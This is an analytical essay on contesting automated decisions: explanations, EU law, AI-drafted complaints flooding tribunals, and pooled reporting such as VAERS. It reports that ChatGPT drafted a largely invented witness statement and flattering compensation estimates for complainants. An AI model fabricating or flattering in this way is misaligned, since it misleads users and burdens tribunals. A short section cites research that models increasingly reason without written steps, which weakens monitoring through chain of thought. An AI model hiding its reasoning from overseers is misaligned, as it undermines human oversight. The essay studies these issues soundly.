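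The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated whether the bank had discriminated against women. According to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the department analysed nearly 400,000 applications from the state and found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. It found no unlawful discrimination. It also asked the bank to explain its decisions about the people who had complained to the department, and the bank gave lawful reasons in every case. Couples who shared their finances often had different credit histories. Only one spouse might be named on the mortgage, or one might have several credit cards and the other just one.

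The husbands were therefore good enough comparisons to justify an investigation, but not to prove discrimination. The higher limits don't prove that the original ones were wrong either. The bank may have found mistakes in the two women's files, or it may have wanted the bad publicity to stop. An overturn rate would count both complaints as successful, whatever the bank's reason.

The regulator's comparison shows that the bank treated men and women with similar credit records alike, but not that those records predict repayment equally well for both. The Department of Financial Services says that even lawful credit scoring can perpetuate past discrimination, and that its findings don't disprove unequal access to credit. A woman whose husband is the only one named on their mortgage may be as likely to repay as he is. To find out, the bank would have to give some women in her position a higher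 limit than their records support and see whether they repaid.

The complaints did reveal other faults. Customer service staff could not explain the credit limits, and new customers had to wait six months before they could appeal, a rule the bank then dropped. But almost all the people who complained to the regulator had done well in earlier credit applications and were surprised by the result, so they were not typical of people with credit problems. Someone used to being refused would have had less reason to suspect that anything was wrong.

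### Complaints that need no counterfactual

Some errors can be found without knowing what would have happened otherwise. A loan applicant doesn't have to prove that she would have repaid if she can show that the bank used somebody else's court record. A student accused of cheating can use evidence that already exists, such as her drafts or a version history, to show that she wrote the essay herself, as Freiesleben and colleagues suggest. A reviewer can also check whether a bank broke its own rules.

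Such errors are common. The Department of Financial Services cites a 2013 finding by the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, that 5% of consumers' credit reports contained errors serious enough to raise their borrowing costs. It also cites a 2004 study by consumer groups in which 25% of reports contained errors that would lead to a refusal. Better prediction doesn't necessarily make these errors rarer, because even an excellent model can go wrong if it receives another person's record. A capable system might, however, detect that something is out of place.

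Software also makes one kind of counterfactual easy to check. If a program always gives the same answer to the same data, the bank can correct the record and rerun the application, much as Holland's observer flicks the light switch. The rerun shows what the program would have decided with the right information. The bank still doesn't know whether the applicant would have repaid, but it no longer has a good reason to rely on the original refusal.

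This answer is strong for errors that leave a trace in the file, but it is less clear how many do. For example, the bank's random loans suggested that about 3,000 of its 10,000 refusals were wrong. If 5% of the refused applicants had a serious error in their credit report, correcting every report would change at most 500 decisions. At least 2,500 people who would have repaid would still be refused, even though their files were accurate. If 25% had a serious error, that number could be as low as 500.

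## Does it matter if a complainant cannot say what went wrong?

A loan refusal can be overturned if someone finds a wrong entry in the borrower's credit file, but people disagree about who should have to find it. On one view, the borrower need only report the bad result and the reviewer should work out the cause, just as a patient can tell her doctor that her knee hurts without knowing which ligament she has torn. On the opposing view, a complaint has to give some reason to think the decision was wrong. Otherwise the reviewer has nothing to weigh against the bank's own assessment and will dismiss the complaint, so people need to know why the bank refused them before they can complain effectively.

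How much a complainant has to do depends on which view is right. If complaints work like symptoms, the borrower can do the naming and claiming that Felstiner, Abel and Sarat describe, and leave most of the blaming to the reviewer, who finds out whether anyone made a mistake. If complaints are arguments, she needs a theory of what went wrong before she claims, so someone who can name her injury but can't explain it never makes a claim.

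Malpractice claims often signal an error without identifying it. Most of the claims that Studdert, Mello and colleagues reviewed involved an error, although many patients could find out what had happened only by filing a claim. A complaint can also be useful when the complainant is wrong about the cause. The regulator found no unlawful discrimination behind the Apple Card complaints, but its investigation exposed a flaw in the bank's appeals process.

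Diagnosis takes a lot of reviewers' time, however, when most complaints are unfounded. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 complaints, of which 10 are justified. A reviewer can check one specific claim, such as a wrong date of birth, in five minutes, but needs two hours to search a whole file for any possible mistake. The bank needs about 83 hours if every complainant gives a checkable reason, and 2,000 hours if nobody does, so it will be tempted to dismiss complaints that come without reasons. But asking for reasons only helps if the people the bank wronged are more likely to have good ones than other complainants, and AI can now draft a plausible reason for anybody.

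There is also a moral case for giving people reasons. Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have a right to something if they need it to protect an important interest from a serious threat and the burden of providing it is tolerable. Here the interest is "informed self-advocacy", the ability to put one's interests and values to a decision-maker and to plan one's conduct around the rules. This matters most in institutions that have power over people and that they cannot simply leave, such as a tax office. Someone who doesn't know the rule cannot follow it or argue that it doesn't fit her case. Vredenburgh concludes that institutions owe it to people to explain which rule produced a decision and what justifies that rule.

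*No right to an explanation* replies that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no such right. Whether they have one is a separate question from whether explanations help to correct errors. An institution might owe people explanations out of respect even if these never changed a decision, or it might discover mistakes by giving explanations it didn't owe. To judge whether explanations help to correct errors, we have to look at what explanations of AI decisions contain.

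### What an explanation can prove

Several methods explain a model's decision by changing the inputs and recording how the output changes. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have reversed the decision. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a straight line to the model's outputs for cases close to the applicant's and so estimates whether each fact about her raised or lowered her score. An anchor is a rule that settles the decision for nearly all similar cases, whatever else about them varies. Freiesleben and colleagues show that all three can reveal an error somewhere near the applicant's case, but none is enough to show that the decision about her was wrong.

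A model trained on 1,000 German credit records refused an applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344, but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. The applicant seems to have strong grounds for complaint, because two applications so alike should get the same answer, and asking for slightly more money shouldn't help.

If that is right, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but the explanation doesn't show which. Suppose the bank lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 50%, and that the chances are as follows (the percentages are invented):

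| Amount requested | Model's estimate | True chance of repayment | Model's decision | Decision the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,344 | 45% | 42% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 1,382 | 55% | 41% | Approve | Refuse |

The applicant has found a real error, but the error was approving the request at 1,382. The bank could fix the model and refuse both requests.

According to LIME, asking for more money also raised the same applicant's score. This proves even less, because an estimate can be wrong without making any decision wrong. Suppose the model's estimate of the chance of repayment rose from 30% to 35% as the loan got larger, while the true chance fell from 32% to 31%. The model would wrongly rate larger loans as safer, but the bank would still be right to refuse them all.

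An applicant might learn from an anchor that the model refuses people who have little in their current account and want to borrow for more than 31 months. Suppose she believes that good savings are enough to justify such a loan. If she is right, the model wrongly refuses applicants similar to her who have good savings, but she may not have good savings herself. If she does, her belief already implies that the model was wrong to refuse her. She then has to prove that belief, and the anchor doesn't help her do that.

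The model that refused the loan of 1,344 was deliberately crude. It was right about 68% of its test cases, slightly worse than approving everybody, since 70% of the applicants were good risks. A good model should produce fewer absurdities for applicants to find. When a very capable system contradicts an applicant's intuition, the intuition is also more likely to be mistaken. For example, Freiesleben and colleagues point out that a higher income usually makes repayment more likely, but that exceptionally high incomes may go with irregular earnings. Explanations will therefore probably give people fewer sound objections as AI improves.

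### What can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should, by a bank's own standards, persuade it to reverse a refusal: equally good models that give conflicting results, false data and overlooked facts.

Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random number that starts the process. A bank that repeated the training with different choices would get models that were about equally accurate overall but disagreed about some applicants. Suppose it trains 100 models, of which 70 refuse an applicant and 30 approve her. Only one answer can be correct on the evidence. If she should be refused, 30 models are wrong about her, and if she should be approved, 70 are. Either way, at least 30% of the models get her case wrong. If *q* is the share of models that approve her, the general rule is:

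share of models that are wrong about her ≥ the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*

The 30% is the share of all 100 models that would approve her, not the chance that the bank wrongly refused her. Since the bank did refuse her, its model is one of the other 70, and those 70 are either all right about her or all wrong. The split does show that her result depended partly on which model the bank happened to train. The bank could answer that most of the models would refuse her, but that is a reason to use the majority decision of all 100, and the bank relied on only one.

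Models are most likely to disagree about borderline applicants. If the threshold is 80% and the estimates run from 78% to 82%, some models will approve the applicant and others will refuse her even though they nearly agree about her chances, and an approval would be barely better justified than a refusal. Agreement doesn't prove much either, because a hundred models trained on the same records can all make the same mistake. The rule would then still give a minimum of zero.

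False data is a simpler case, because the bank can correct the entry and rerun the model. But the applicant must first find the false entry, and she usually knows only the facts she entered herself. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want banks to show applicants the data used and give them "what-if access", which lets them try a limited number of alternative inputs.

Sometimes every entry in an applicant's file is correct, but the file leaves out something important. For example, a bank may refuse a loan to a self-employed applicant with an unsteady income who has just signed a three-year contract with a hospital. The refusal was correct on the bank's data, but the contract can still be grounds for overturning it, because the bank should decide on all the available evidence. Such facts come closest to showing that she would have repaid, which nobody can observe if she never gets the loan.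 But they are hard to use, because the bank's model has no input for signed contracts. She has to persuade a person that the contract makes her likely enough to repay, and that person may be a worse judge of credit risk than the model.

The applicant can use any of this evidence without understanding how the model reasons. If she said only that she objects, the bank could still train the other models, as the symptom view suggests. But she may be the only one who knows that an entry is false or that a contract exists. To find such errors, a reviewer has to show her the file and ask her questions, much as a doctor asks a patient where it hurts and when it started.

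### Do people who see the evidence win more often?

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, collected 168 legal and regulatory challenges to algorithmic decisions in 19 countries, in areas such as hiring, housing, credit and policing. Some of the people bringing them could see evidence about the system, ranging from patterns in its outputs to its data and logic. Others saw only the decision and perhaps a basic explanation. Of the challenges, 120 had ended:

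| | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Some access to evidence** | 101 | 8 | 93% |
| **No access to evidence** | 1 | 10 | 9% |

Six of the eight failures with access were claims against online platforms, which Stewart attributes to Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

Explanations made no visible difference to the success rate. About 94% of challengers with access to evidence succeeded, whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. Four challengers received a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all four lost. Four cases are too few to prove much, but they fit the argument that an explanation alone rarely shows that a decision is wrong.

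The gap between 93% and 9% almost certainly overstates the effect of access, and Stewart doesn't claim that access caused the successes. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and people with strong cases may find it easier to get evidence. Regulators can often demand evidence, and their enforcement actions count as successes. Facebook's $650 million settlement for using facial recognition without consent also counts as a success, although that dispute wasn't about whether a decision was correct. Three of the failures without access concerned Uber and Lyft drivers whose claims ran into arbitration agreements, so a lack of evidence may not be why they failed.

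The classification is also shaky. Stewart coded every case alone, and the totals differ from one table to another. The text describes three challengers as having lost despite having access, but the list of cases shows them as having had no access. The bottom row has only 11 challenges, so a few such changes matter, although the gap would remain large.

In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim, such as that the system penalised applicants over 50, and no access if they could say only that it was biased. "Access" therefore partly means being able to say what went wrong, and the study may show that people who can do so tend to win. The argument view predicts this, at least in court, where claimants have to make their own case. A complaints desk that investigates on the complainant's behalf might get different results.

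Stewart wants people to be able to test the system themselves, with up to 50 queries for each decision. In an invented example, hiring software gives a 58-year-old engineer a score of 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. As in the loan example, she has shown only that one of the two scores is wrong. But if the law forbids the employer to hold her age against her, the difference itself is a ground for complaint, and she doesn't have to prove that she deserved to pass. Such tests are therefore stronger evidence of discrimination than of ordinary error.

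People can also challenge how an organisation reached a decision. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 disputes, many of them prominent, and found that the outcome depended partly on how tangible the harm was and how easily people could attribute it. They advise challengers to appeal to procedural rights instead of relying only on technical arguments. Someone who can't say what is wrong with a model may still be able to object that nobody told her which data it used. That objection might win her a new review, but it isn't evidence that the first decision was wrong.

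### What EU law gives complainants

European law already gives people access to some of this evidence. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them, which may reveal a false entry. If software alone made a decision with serious effects on them, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 restricts such decisions. Where it allows them, people can generally contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene. They don't have to say what went wrong, but the article doesn't specify how thoroughly anyone must investigate.

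*Explanation and the right to explanation* notes that it has been controversial whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice largely settled this question in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to the customer's data. Giving the customer a complex formula would not be enough. An agency that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

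The court suggested that an agency might meet this duty by telling people how far the result would have changed with different data. This is close to a counterfactual explanation and, by itself, has the same weakness. It is much more useful to someone who has also seen her data and knows that an entry is false, because she can use it to tell whether the mistake affected the result.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may go further. They connect the right to give one's point of view with the submission of overlooked facts, and think a right to an explanation could include what-if access and information about disagreement between models. They concede that this could be expensive for companies and expose trade secrets. Stewart is less optimistic about the law as it stands, and says Article 22 yields only explanations in practice.

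Article 22 also doesn't apply if a person genuinely makes the decision with the software's help. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers many such cases. It applies when a decision seriously affects someone and an organisation based it on the output of a system that the Act lists as high-risk, such as one used for hiring or credit scoring. That person can then ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

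This right was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, with a new date of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Since Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, people may have to wait until then to use it. Even then, it will only let them get an explanation, not test the system.

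### When the reviewer cannot read the reasoning either

The symptom view depends on the reviewer being able to diagnose the error. Many language models make this easier by writing out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose such a model reads 120 documents, writes that a woman went back to work in March, and refuses her a disability benefit. She complains only that the refusal is wrong. The reviewer reads the model's reasoning, opens the letter that mentions the return to work, and finds that it is about her sister.

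Reviewers may not be able to rely on such notes for long. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected. AISI gave models maths problems to solve without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models.

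An official might well spend less than 40 minutes thinking about a benefit claim, but skill at maths problems may not carry over to medical records. OpenAI's researchers expect the trend to continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better basic training to greater ability to reason without writing. It concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning, though it calls its measures imperfect.

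Credit-scoring reviewers lose little without written reasoning, because ordinary statistical models never produced any. They can still correct the data, add a missing fact or compare several models. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise treats a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence as ways to tell whether it is working as intended.

In the benefit case, the reviewer could run the system 120 times, leaving out a different document each time. If the refusal becomes an approval when the sister's letter is missing, the reviewer knows to check that letter. Nobody could do this with a human official, who can't forget a letter they have already read. The method can fail if two letters contain the same mistake, because leaving out either one may not change the decision. If the system sometimes gives different answers to the same file, the reviewer needs many more runs.

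The reviewer also needs the model that made the decision, which the company may have replaced by then. Stewart proposes that companies be required to keep the old version, and that the reviewer presume in the complainant's favour if they don't. Without such a rule, a company could make a complaint impossible to investigate by updating its software.

Reruns are much less help with a pure error of judgement. Suppose every document is accurate, nothing is missing and comparable models reach the same decision, but the system gave too little weight to a specialist's report. Rerunning the case without the report could show that it had little effect, but not that it should have had more. A reviewer who could read the reasoning and knew enough medicine might notice the mistake. The claimant can't help, because there is no false entry or missing fact to point out. A more capable system should detect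 that a letter is about somebody's sister, so a growing share of its remaining errors may be errors of judgement. A reviewer examining one such complaint may find nothing wrong, whether or not the claimant gives a reason.

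## What happens when AI helps people write complaints?

A woman who thinks she was wrongly refused a benefit but can't say why can now show the refusal letter to a chatbot. The chatbot can explain the rule the agency applied, tell her to request her file, and help her check it for mistakes, such as a letter that is really about her sister. It can then draft the appeal. If reviewers take a complaint seriously only when it contains an argument, chatbots can give laypeople the arguments they have mostly lacked.

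Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) argue in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* that AI can lower all three burdens that earlier work identified in dealing with a government: working out the rules, completing the steps, and the emotional toll of repeated contact with officials. McNamara (2026), in *Landmark AI victory in Fair Work Commission*, reports that AI helped to win a dispute over casual employment at Australia's workplace tribunal. But a chatbot usually knows only what a refused borrower tells it, and it can't find out whether she would have repaid.

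### Effort as a filter

The effort of complaining also deterred some unfounded complaints. In the earlier example of filing costs, an applicant gains by filing once a chatbot brings the cost below 10, even if she knows the bank was right to refuse her.

A smaller fall in the cost of filing would help. If it fell from 20 to 12, filing would be worthwhile for anyone who put the chance of a mistake above 4%, instead of 20%. Wronged people with only a weak suspicion would then file, while anyone who knew she had been rightly refused still would not. Unfortunately, nothing ensures that the cost will stop falling at 12.

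Justice Adam Hatcher, the president of the Fair Work Commission, tried using ChatGPT to write a complaint, according to Dynamic Business' *AI-written Fair Work claims are surging*. He told it that he had been dismissed and gave it a few basic facts. In less than ten minutes he had an application ready to file and a witness statement containing "a substantially-invented story". ChatGPT also suggested that he could expect between $15,000 and $40,000.

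That estimate may matter as much as the speed, because people who overrate their chances will file weaker cases. The Commission hired consultants to study how its users work with AI. They found that flattering or invented answers can raise applicants' expectations, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Beware of using AI when preparing FWC cases* (2026). They also found that AI had lowered the administrative, cognitive and emotional barriers that used to make some people give up before filing. Presumably some of those people had good cases. The effort of filing is a crude filter, since it keeps out people who are ill or write badly as well as people who know they have no case.

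### Is AI flooding complaint bodies?

Schmitz and colleagues looked for public services where AI may already have caused a surge in demand. A language model searched the web for candidates in 13 areas of government in 12 countries, and a person checked the results. The model named 2,288 services, and 84 of them, in 11 jurisdictions, met three conditions: AI could plausibly make requests easier, there was evidence that demand had changed accordingly, and an official or reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. The 84 include courts and complaint bodies, but also planning consultations and requests for government documents.

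Government officials blamed AI in 58 of the cases (69%), while only outside sources did in the other 26. Requests became longer or more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, including 42 cases where both happened. Some letters to German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, ran to more than 4,000 pages.

None of this shows that AI caused the surges, and Schmitz and colleagues don't claim that it does. Demand for public services has many causes, and some of the increases began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Only 25 of the cases include figures for volume over time. The search kept only services where somebody had blamed AI, so we can't tell from it how many services had similar surges for other reasons, or had none even though their users rely heavily on AI.

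Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require officials in many countries and services to have made the same mistake independently. This is reasonable, but the officials may not have judged independently. They read the same news about AI, and a new technology is a convenient thing to blame for a backlog.

The increases are large. The figures below come from Schmitz and colleagues, Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*, Loc's *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (2026), and the Fair Work Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026).

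| Body | Period | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Some German social courts | 2024 to 2025 | 55% |
| UK employment tribunals | One year | 39% |
| The Property Ombudsman (UK) | First half of 2024 to first half of 2026 | More than 50% |
| Fair Work Commission (Australia) | Three years to June 2026 (expected) | More than 70% |

Until 2023 the Fair Work Commission normally received just over 30,000 applications a year, according to Gadens' *The impact of generative AI on the Fair Work Commission*. It received 44,075 in the year to June 2025 and 44,039 in the first ten months of the following year. Hatcher attributes the growth mainly to AI, because changes in the labour market don't explain it. The Property Ombudsman also gives other reasons, including new legislation on renters' rights.

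For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained monthly figures from a dozen British complaints services and found a broad rise in complaints, but none of the services seemed to have formally analysed AI's part in it. These services mostly hear complaints about employers, companies and public authorities. The figures don't separate out complaints about automated decisions, so they are evidence about AI as a tool for complaining, but offer little evidence of how often people challenge decisions made by AI.

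### What reviewers say they are receiving

Reviewers most often mention the length of AI-assisted complaints. *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*, by the law firm CMS, describes complaints to schools, hospitals and public bodies that are longer than before, often contain inaccurate or irrelevant material, and take up a disproportionate amount of staff time. Requests for government documents have changed in the same way. Leiu, in *Dealing with AI-assisted FOIA requests*, writes that British authorities often find it harder to identify what information the person wants. Brennan's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (2026) reports that Ireland's Data Protection Commission has asked people to submit "something short and to the point".

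A real grievance can get lost in a long AI-written complaint. Suppose a worker's only good point is that her employer miscounted her hours. A chatbot may put that point on page nine, after eight pages about discrimination law, and a hurried reviewer may never reach it. A two-sentence complaint about the hours, even a clumsy one, would have served her better.

A well-organised complaint is also weaker evidence than it once was that somebody thought hard about the case or paid a lawyer to do so. Hatcher says in iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* that the Commission now finds it harder to identify and dispose of cases without reasonable prospects of success, which affects its ability to deliver quick justice to people with good cases.

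HRD's *Fair Work Commission sets new rules for AI use in cases* reports that about 40% of the 408 applicants the consultants surveyed had used AI. Members of the Commission, who decide its cases, saw signs of AI use in 50% to 75% of their cases, though they were counting employers' use as well. Some applicants checked the chatbot's answers and asked it to argue against them. Those who accepted whatever it told them were more likely to file weak claims, expect too much money and, in some instances, cite cases that don't exist. The consultants relied on surveys, interviews and workshops, so their findings show what people said about the claims, not whether the claims had merit.

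Some of the other sources have an interest in the matter. Buck (2026), in *The five-minute complaint and the five-day investigation*, accepts that AI helps consumers express legitimate concerns, but argues that many of the resulting complaints are far more complex than their evidence warrants. Buck is the chief executive of a company in the financial sector, where firms have to answer such complaints, and law firms like CMS advise organisations that receive them. They may well be right about the length of the complaints, which anyone can measure, but they are less reliable judges of how many are unfounded.

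### Do complaints written with AI succeed more often?

Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, estimate that using AI to write a complaint raised a consumer's chance of getting relief, such as a refund or a correction, by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). They analysed 1,134,512 complaints that consumers sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US government agency, between 2015 and 2024. The agency passes each complaint to the company concerned, which decides whether to offer relief.

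*The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, used a detection program to sort complaints sent after ChatGPT's release. Companies gave relief in 49.3% of those that AI had probably written and 39.9% of those that people had probably written themselves. But people who use AI may differ in other ways, so the study also compared areas with different levels of English proficiency and internet access. Both affect how many people use AI, and the study assumed they had no other effect on relief. In a test on complaints from before ChatGPT, the assumption held up well for English but less clearly for internet access.

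For a set of experiments, ChatGPT rewrote 20 real complaints to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional, without changing the facts. In one experiment, 301 people rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to pay compensation, and the rewritten complaints scored about 0.3 points higher than the originals.

This is good news for somebody with a real grievance and poor English. But the rewriting didn't change the facts, so it could help an unfounded complaint just as much. The researchers didn't know which complaints were justified. Companies may have understood more of their own mistakes, or they may have given in more often to people who sounded as if they might sue.

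If it is partly the second, the damage could be considerable. Suppose AI raises an applicant's chance of reversing a correct refusal from 10% to 17%. Filing is then worth 17 to her, so a cost of 12 no longer deters her. Better writing could also mislead reviewers. At the lowest error rate in the million-decision example, upholding one more unfounded complaint in every hundred would add about as many wrong decisions as there were justified complaints.

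The advantage may not last. The data end in March 2024, when AI had probably written just under 10% of the complaints. If polished complaints do well because they stand out, they will lose that advantage once all complaints are polished.

No tribunal or ombudsman appears to have published success rates for complaints with and without AI. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that using AI improves people's chances in the German social courts, and Rosenbaum leaves the question open. Individual stories are mixed. Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case* describes one worker who won a dispute over casual employment with AI's help and another whose use of AI cost them $1,230.

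### Fees, limits, forms and more reviewers

Governments had explicitly responded in 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. They introduced AI tools of their own in 21 cases, made it harder to submit a request in 14, and made small changes to the service in 13. Based on earlier surges, Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to contain most of the demand, but did not measure whether any worked. A service can also contain demand by turning away people with valid requests.

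If AI removes the effort of writing a complaint, a fee of 20 restores the filter that effort provided, at least for people who know whether the bank wronged them. The fee also filters by income. A complaint is worth 60 to an applicant who knows that her refusal was wrong, but she won't file if she is so poor that paying 20 hurts her as much as paying 70 would hurt the average applicant.

Refunding the fee to people who win makes it a better filter. The wronged applicant gets her 20 back 60% of the time, so she expects to pay only 8. An applicant who was rightly refused expects to pay 18, which is more than the complaint is worth to her. A fee of 12 would still deter her. But the poor applicant still has to find the money first, and no fee can separate wronged applicants from the rest if they don't know whether the decision was wrong. The Financial Ombudsman Service's charge on professional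 representatives was partly refundable, but it still seems to have kept out many justified complaints.

Length limits more directly address the problem reviewers describe. They won't stop many unfounded complaints, because a chatbot can write one page as easily as forty, but each complaint will take less time to read. They also cost the complainant no money. Someone with a complicated case and no help may struggle to stay within the limit, so a reviewer should be able to ask for more.

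The Fair Work Commission is removing its paper forms for dismissal claims and wants about 99% of these claims to come through its website, up from 73% in May 2026, with exceptions for people who need another route. How much a form helps depends on what it asks. A form that asks for dates, documents and entries that look wrong gives the reviewer something to check in minutes. Asking for legal grounds will put off people who know only that the result was bad. It will mainly exclude those without a chatbot, because the others will use one to write a plausible answer.

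Since 20 October 2026 the Commission has also required anyone who prepares a document with AI to say so and to confirm that its facts and citations are real. If they don't, the Commission can disregard the document, order them to pay costs or dismiss the case. This should reduce invented citations, but people can still cite real cases in a hopeless claim. Checking citations is also harder for a worker without a lawyer than for the employer's solicitor.

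Increasing review capacity is the only response that turns nobody away, and the other responses do little for wronged people without it. Suppose AI doubles both complaint rates in the million-decision example. Reviewers would then receive about 40,000 complaints instead of 20,000, and 400 would be justified instead of 200. If they have time for only 20,000 and choose them at random, they will still see about 200 justified complaints.

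*Shortened settlement conferences at Fair Work Commission driven by heavy caseloads* (So, 2026) reports that the Commission has instead had to cut the time it spends on settlement meetings. In a more promising pilot, staff aim to contact both sides within 14 days, often before the employer has replied, and try to resolve the dispute informally. In a conversation, the applicant has to explain in her own words what happened, which a long document may hide. The Commission says many cases can end quickly this way, though they may not end correctly.

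### Which complaint rate will rise more?

Making complaints easier to write should raise the catch rate, but no higher than the share of affected people who suspect a mistake. In the first example of a bank's wrongful refusals, half of the people affected suspected a mistake and 30% of those complained, so the catch rate was 15%. If AI made complaining so easy that everyone with a suspicion did it, the rate would reach 50%. To raise it further, AI would have to help people notice errors they had never suspected. It could help them notice a wrong entry in a file, if they thought to show it the file. It could do much less for the driver whose car runs perfectly after an unnecessary engine replacement, unless he kept the old part and a record of the fault.

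There is some evidence that AI reaches people who used to struggle to write complaints. Shin and colleagues found that consumers who would otherwise have done badly were more likely to use it, and that it spread faster at first in areas where more people had limited English. This doesn't prove that the catch rate has risen, since many of these people might have complained anyway, in a worse letter.

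The false complaint rate can grow much more than the catch rate. In the million-decision example, people complain about 20% of wrong decisions and 2% of correct ones, so the catch rate can rise at most fivefold and the false complaint rate at most fiftyfold. If everybody complained about everything, precision would fall to the error rate, and complaints would not help reviewers find errors. Complaint bodies are far from that point, but the consultants' findings about applicants who trust whatever a chatbot tells them suggest that the false complaint rate is already rising. Nobody has measured either rate before and after people began to use AI, so the speed of the rise is unknown.

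The Fair Work Commission could soon learn part of the answer. Its new forms will record whether applicants used AI, so the Commission can compare the outcomes of claims made with and without it, and have someone examine a random sample of each. The comparison depends on applicants answering honestly. The consultants say applicants are more willing to do so if they believe the Commission won't hold their use of AI against them.

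## Can many complaints together show what no single one proves?

A reviewer who can't tell which complaints are justified may still see that something is wrong with the system. Suppose a bank's software refuses 100,000 people, 10% of them self-employed. It handles irregular incomes badly, so 10% of its refusals of self-employed people are wrong, compared with 1% of its other refusals. As in the million-decision example, 20% of wrong decisions and 2% of correct ones lead to complaints.

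| | Refused | Wrongly refused | Complaints about wrong refusals | Complaints about correct refusals | All complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-employed** | 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 180 | 380 |
| **Everyone else** | 90,000 | 900 | 180 | 1,782 | 1,962 |

If the software treated both groups equally well, the self-employed would make about 10% of the complaints, or 234, but they make 380. Chance would rarely move the number by more than 30, so the bank has good evidence of a problem, even though nearly half of the 380 complaints are unfounded and none proves anything by itself.

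Reviewers can now treat complaints from self-employed applicants differently, because each has a 53% chance of being justified, compared with 9% for a complaint from anyone else. If the bank corrects its software and reruns the applications, it will also help the 800 self-employed people who were wrongly refused but never complained.

### How vaccine safety reporting works

Medical regulators have pooled weak reports like these for decades. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have run the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) since 1990. It accepts reports of any health problem after a vaccination, whether or not the vaccine could have caused it. Shimabukuro, Nguyen and colleagues report in *Safety monitoring in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* that the system received about 30,000 US reports a year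 between 2011 and 2014. Patients and parents sent only 14% of them, while health professionals sent 38% and manufacturers 30%. VAERS is therefore better evidence that pooling works in general than that it works for laypeople's complaints.

VAERS doesn't record how many people received each vaccine, so analysts compare the reports about one vaccine with those about others. Suppose 3% of the reports about a new vaccine mention fainting, but only 1% of those about other vaccines do. Dividing 3% by 1% gives a proportional reporting ratio of 3. Analysts treat the result as a signal if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three such reports, and a standard statistical test suggests that the difference isn't due to chance. The FDA stresses that a signal means only that the product may have caused the problem, and it takes further study to find out whether it did.

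The case of RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine, shows why the expected number of cases matters. Within nine months of its approval in August 1998, VAERS had received reports of vaccinated babies with a type of bowel obstruction. Some babies get this condition anyway, so officials used the number of doses and the usual rate to estimate how many cases would have followed vaccination by coincidence. The number of reports was close to that estimate but still below it. But VAERS receives reports of only some cases, so the true number was probably higher than coincidence could explain. The CDC suspended its recommendation, and the manufacturer soon withdrew the vaccine.

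Even a large number of complaints is weak evidence without an expected number to compare it with. In 2015, articles online claimed that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had killed more than 100 Americans in ten years, because VAERS contained that many reports of deaths after vaccination. Government doctors read the medical records and death certificates. Many of the children had already been seriously ill or had died in ways unlikely to involve the vaccine, such as accidents, and the doctors saw no pattern suggesting the vaccine was the cause.

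A large enough excess can also settle individual cases. In *Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US*, Oster, Shay and colleagues (2022) studied reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Among men aged 18 to 24, they counted 52.4 cases per million second doses of the Pfizer vaccine in the week after the injection. Insurance records from before the pandemic suggested that 1.8 was normal. Among men aged 50 to 64, they counted 0.7 and expected 0.8.

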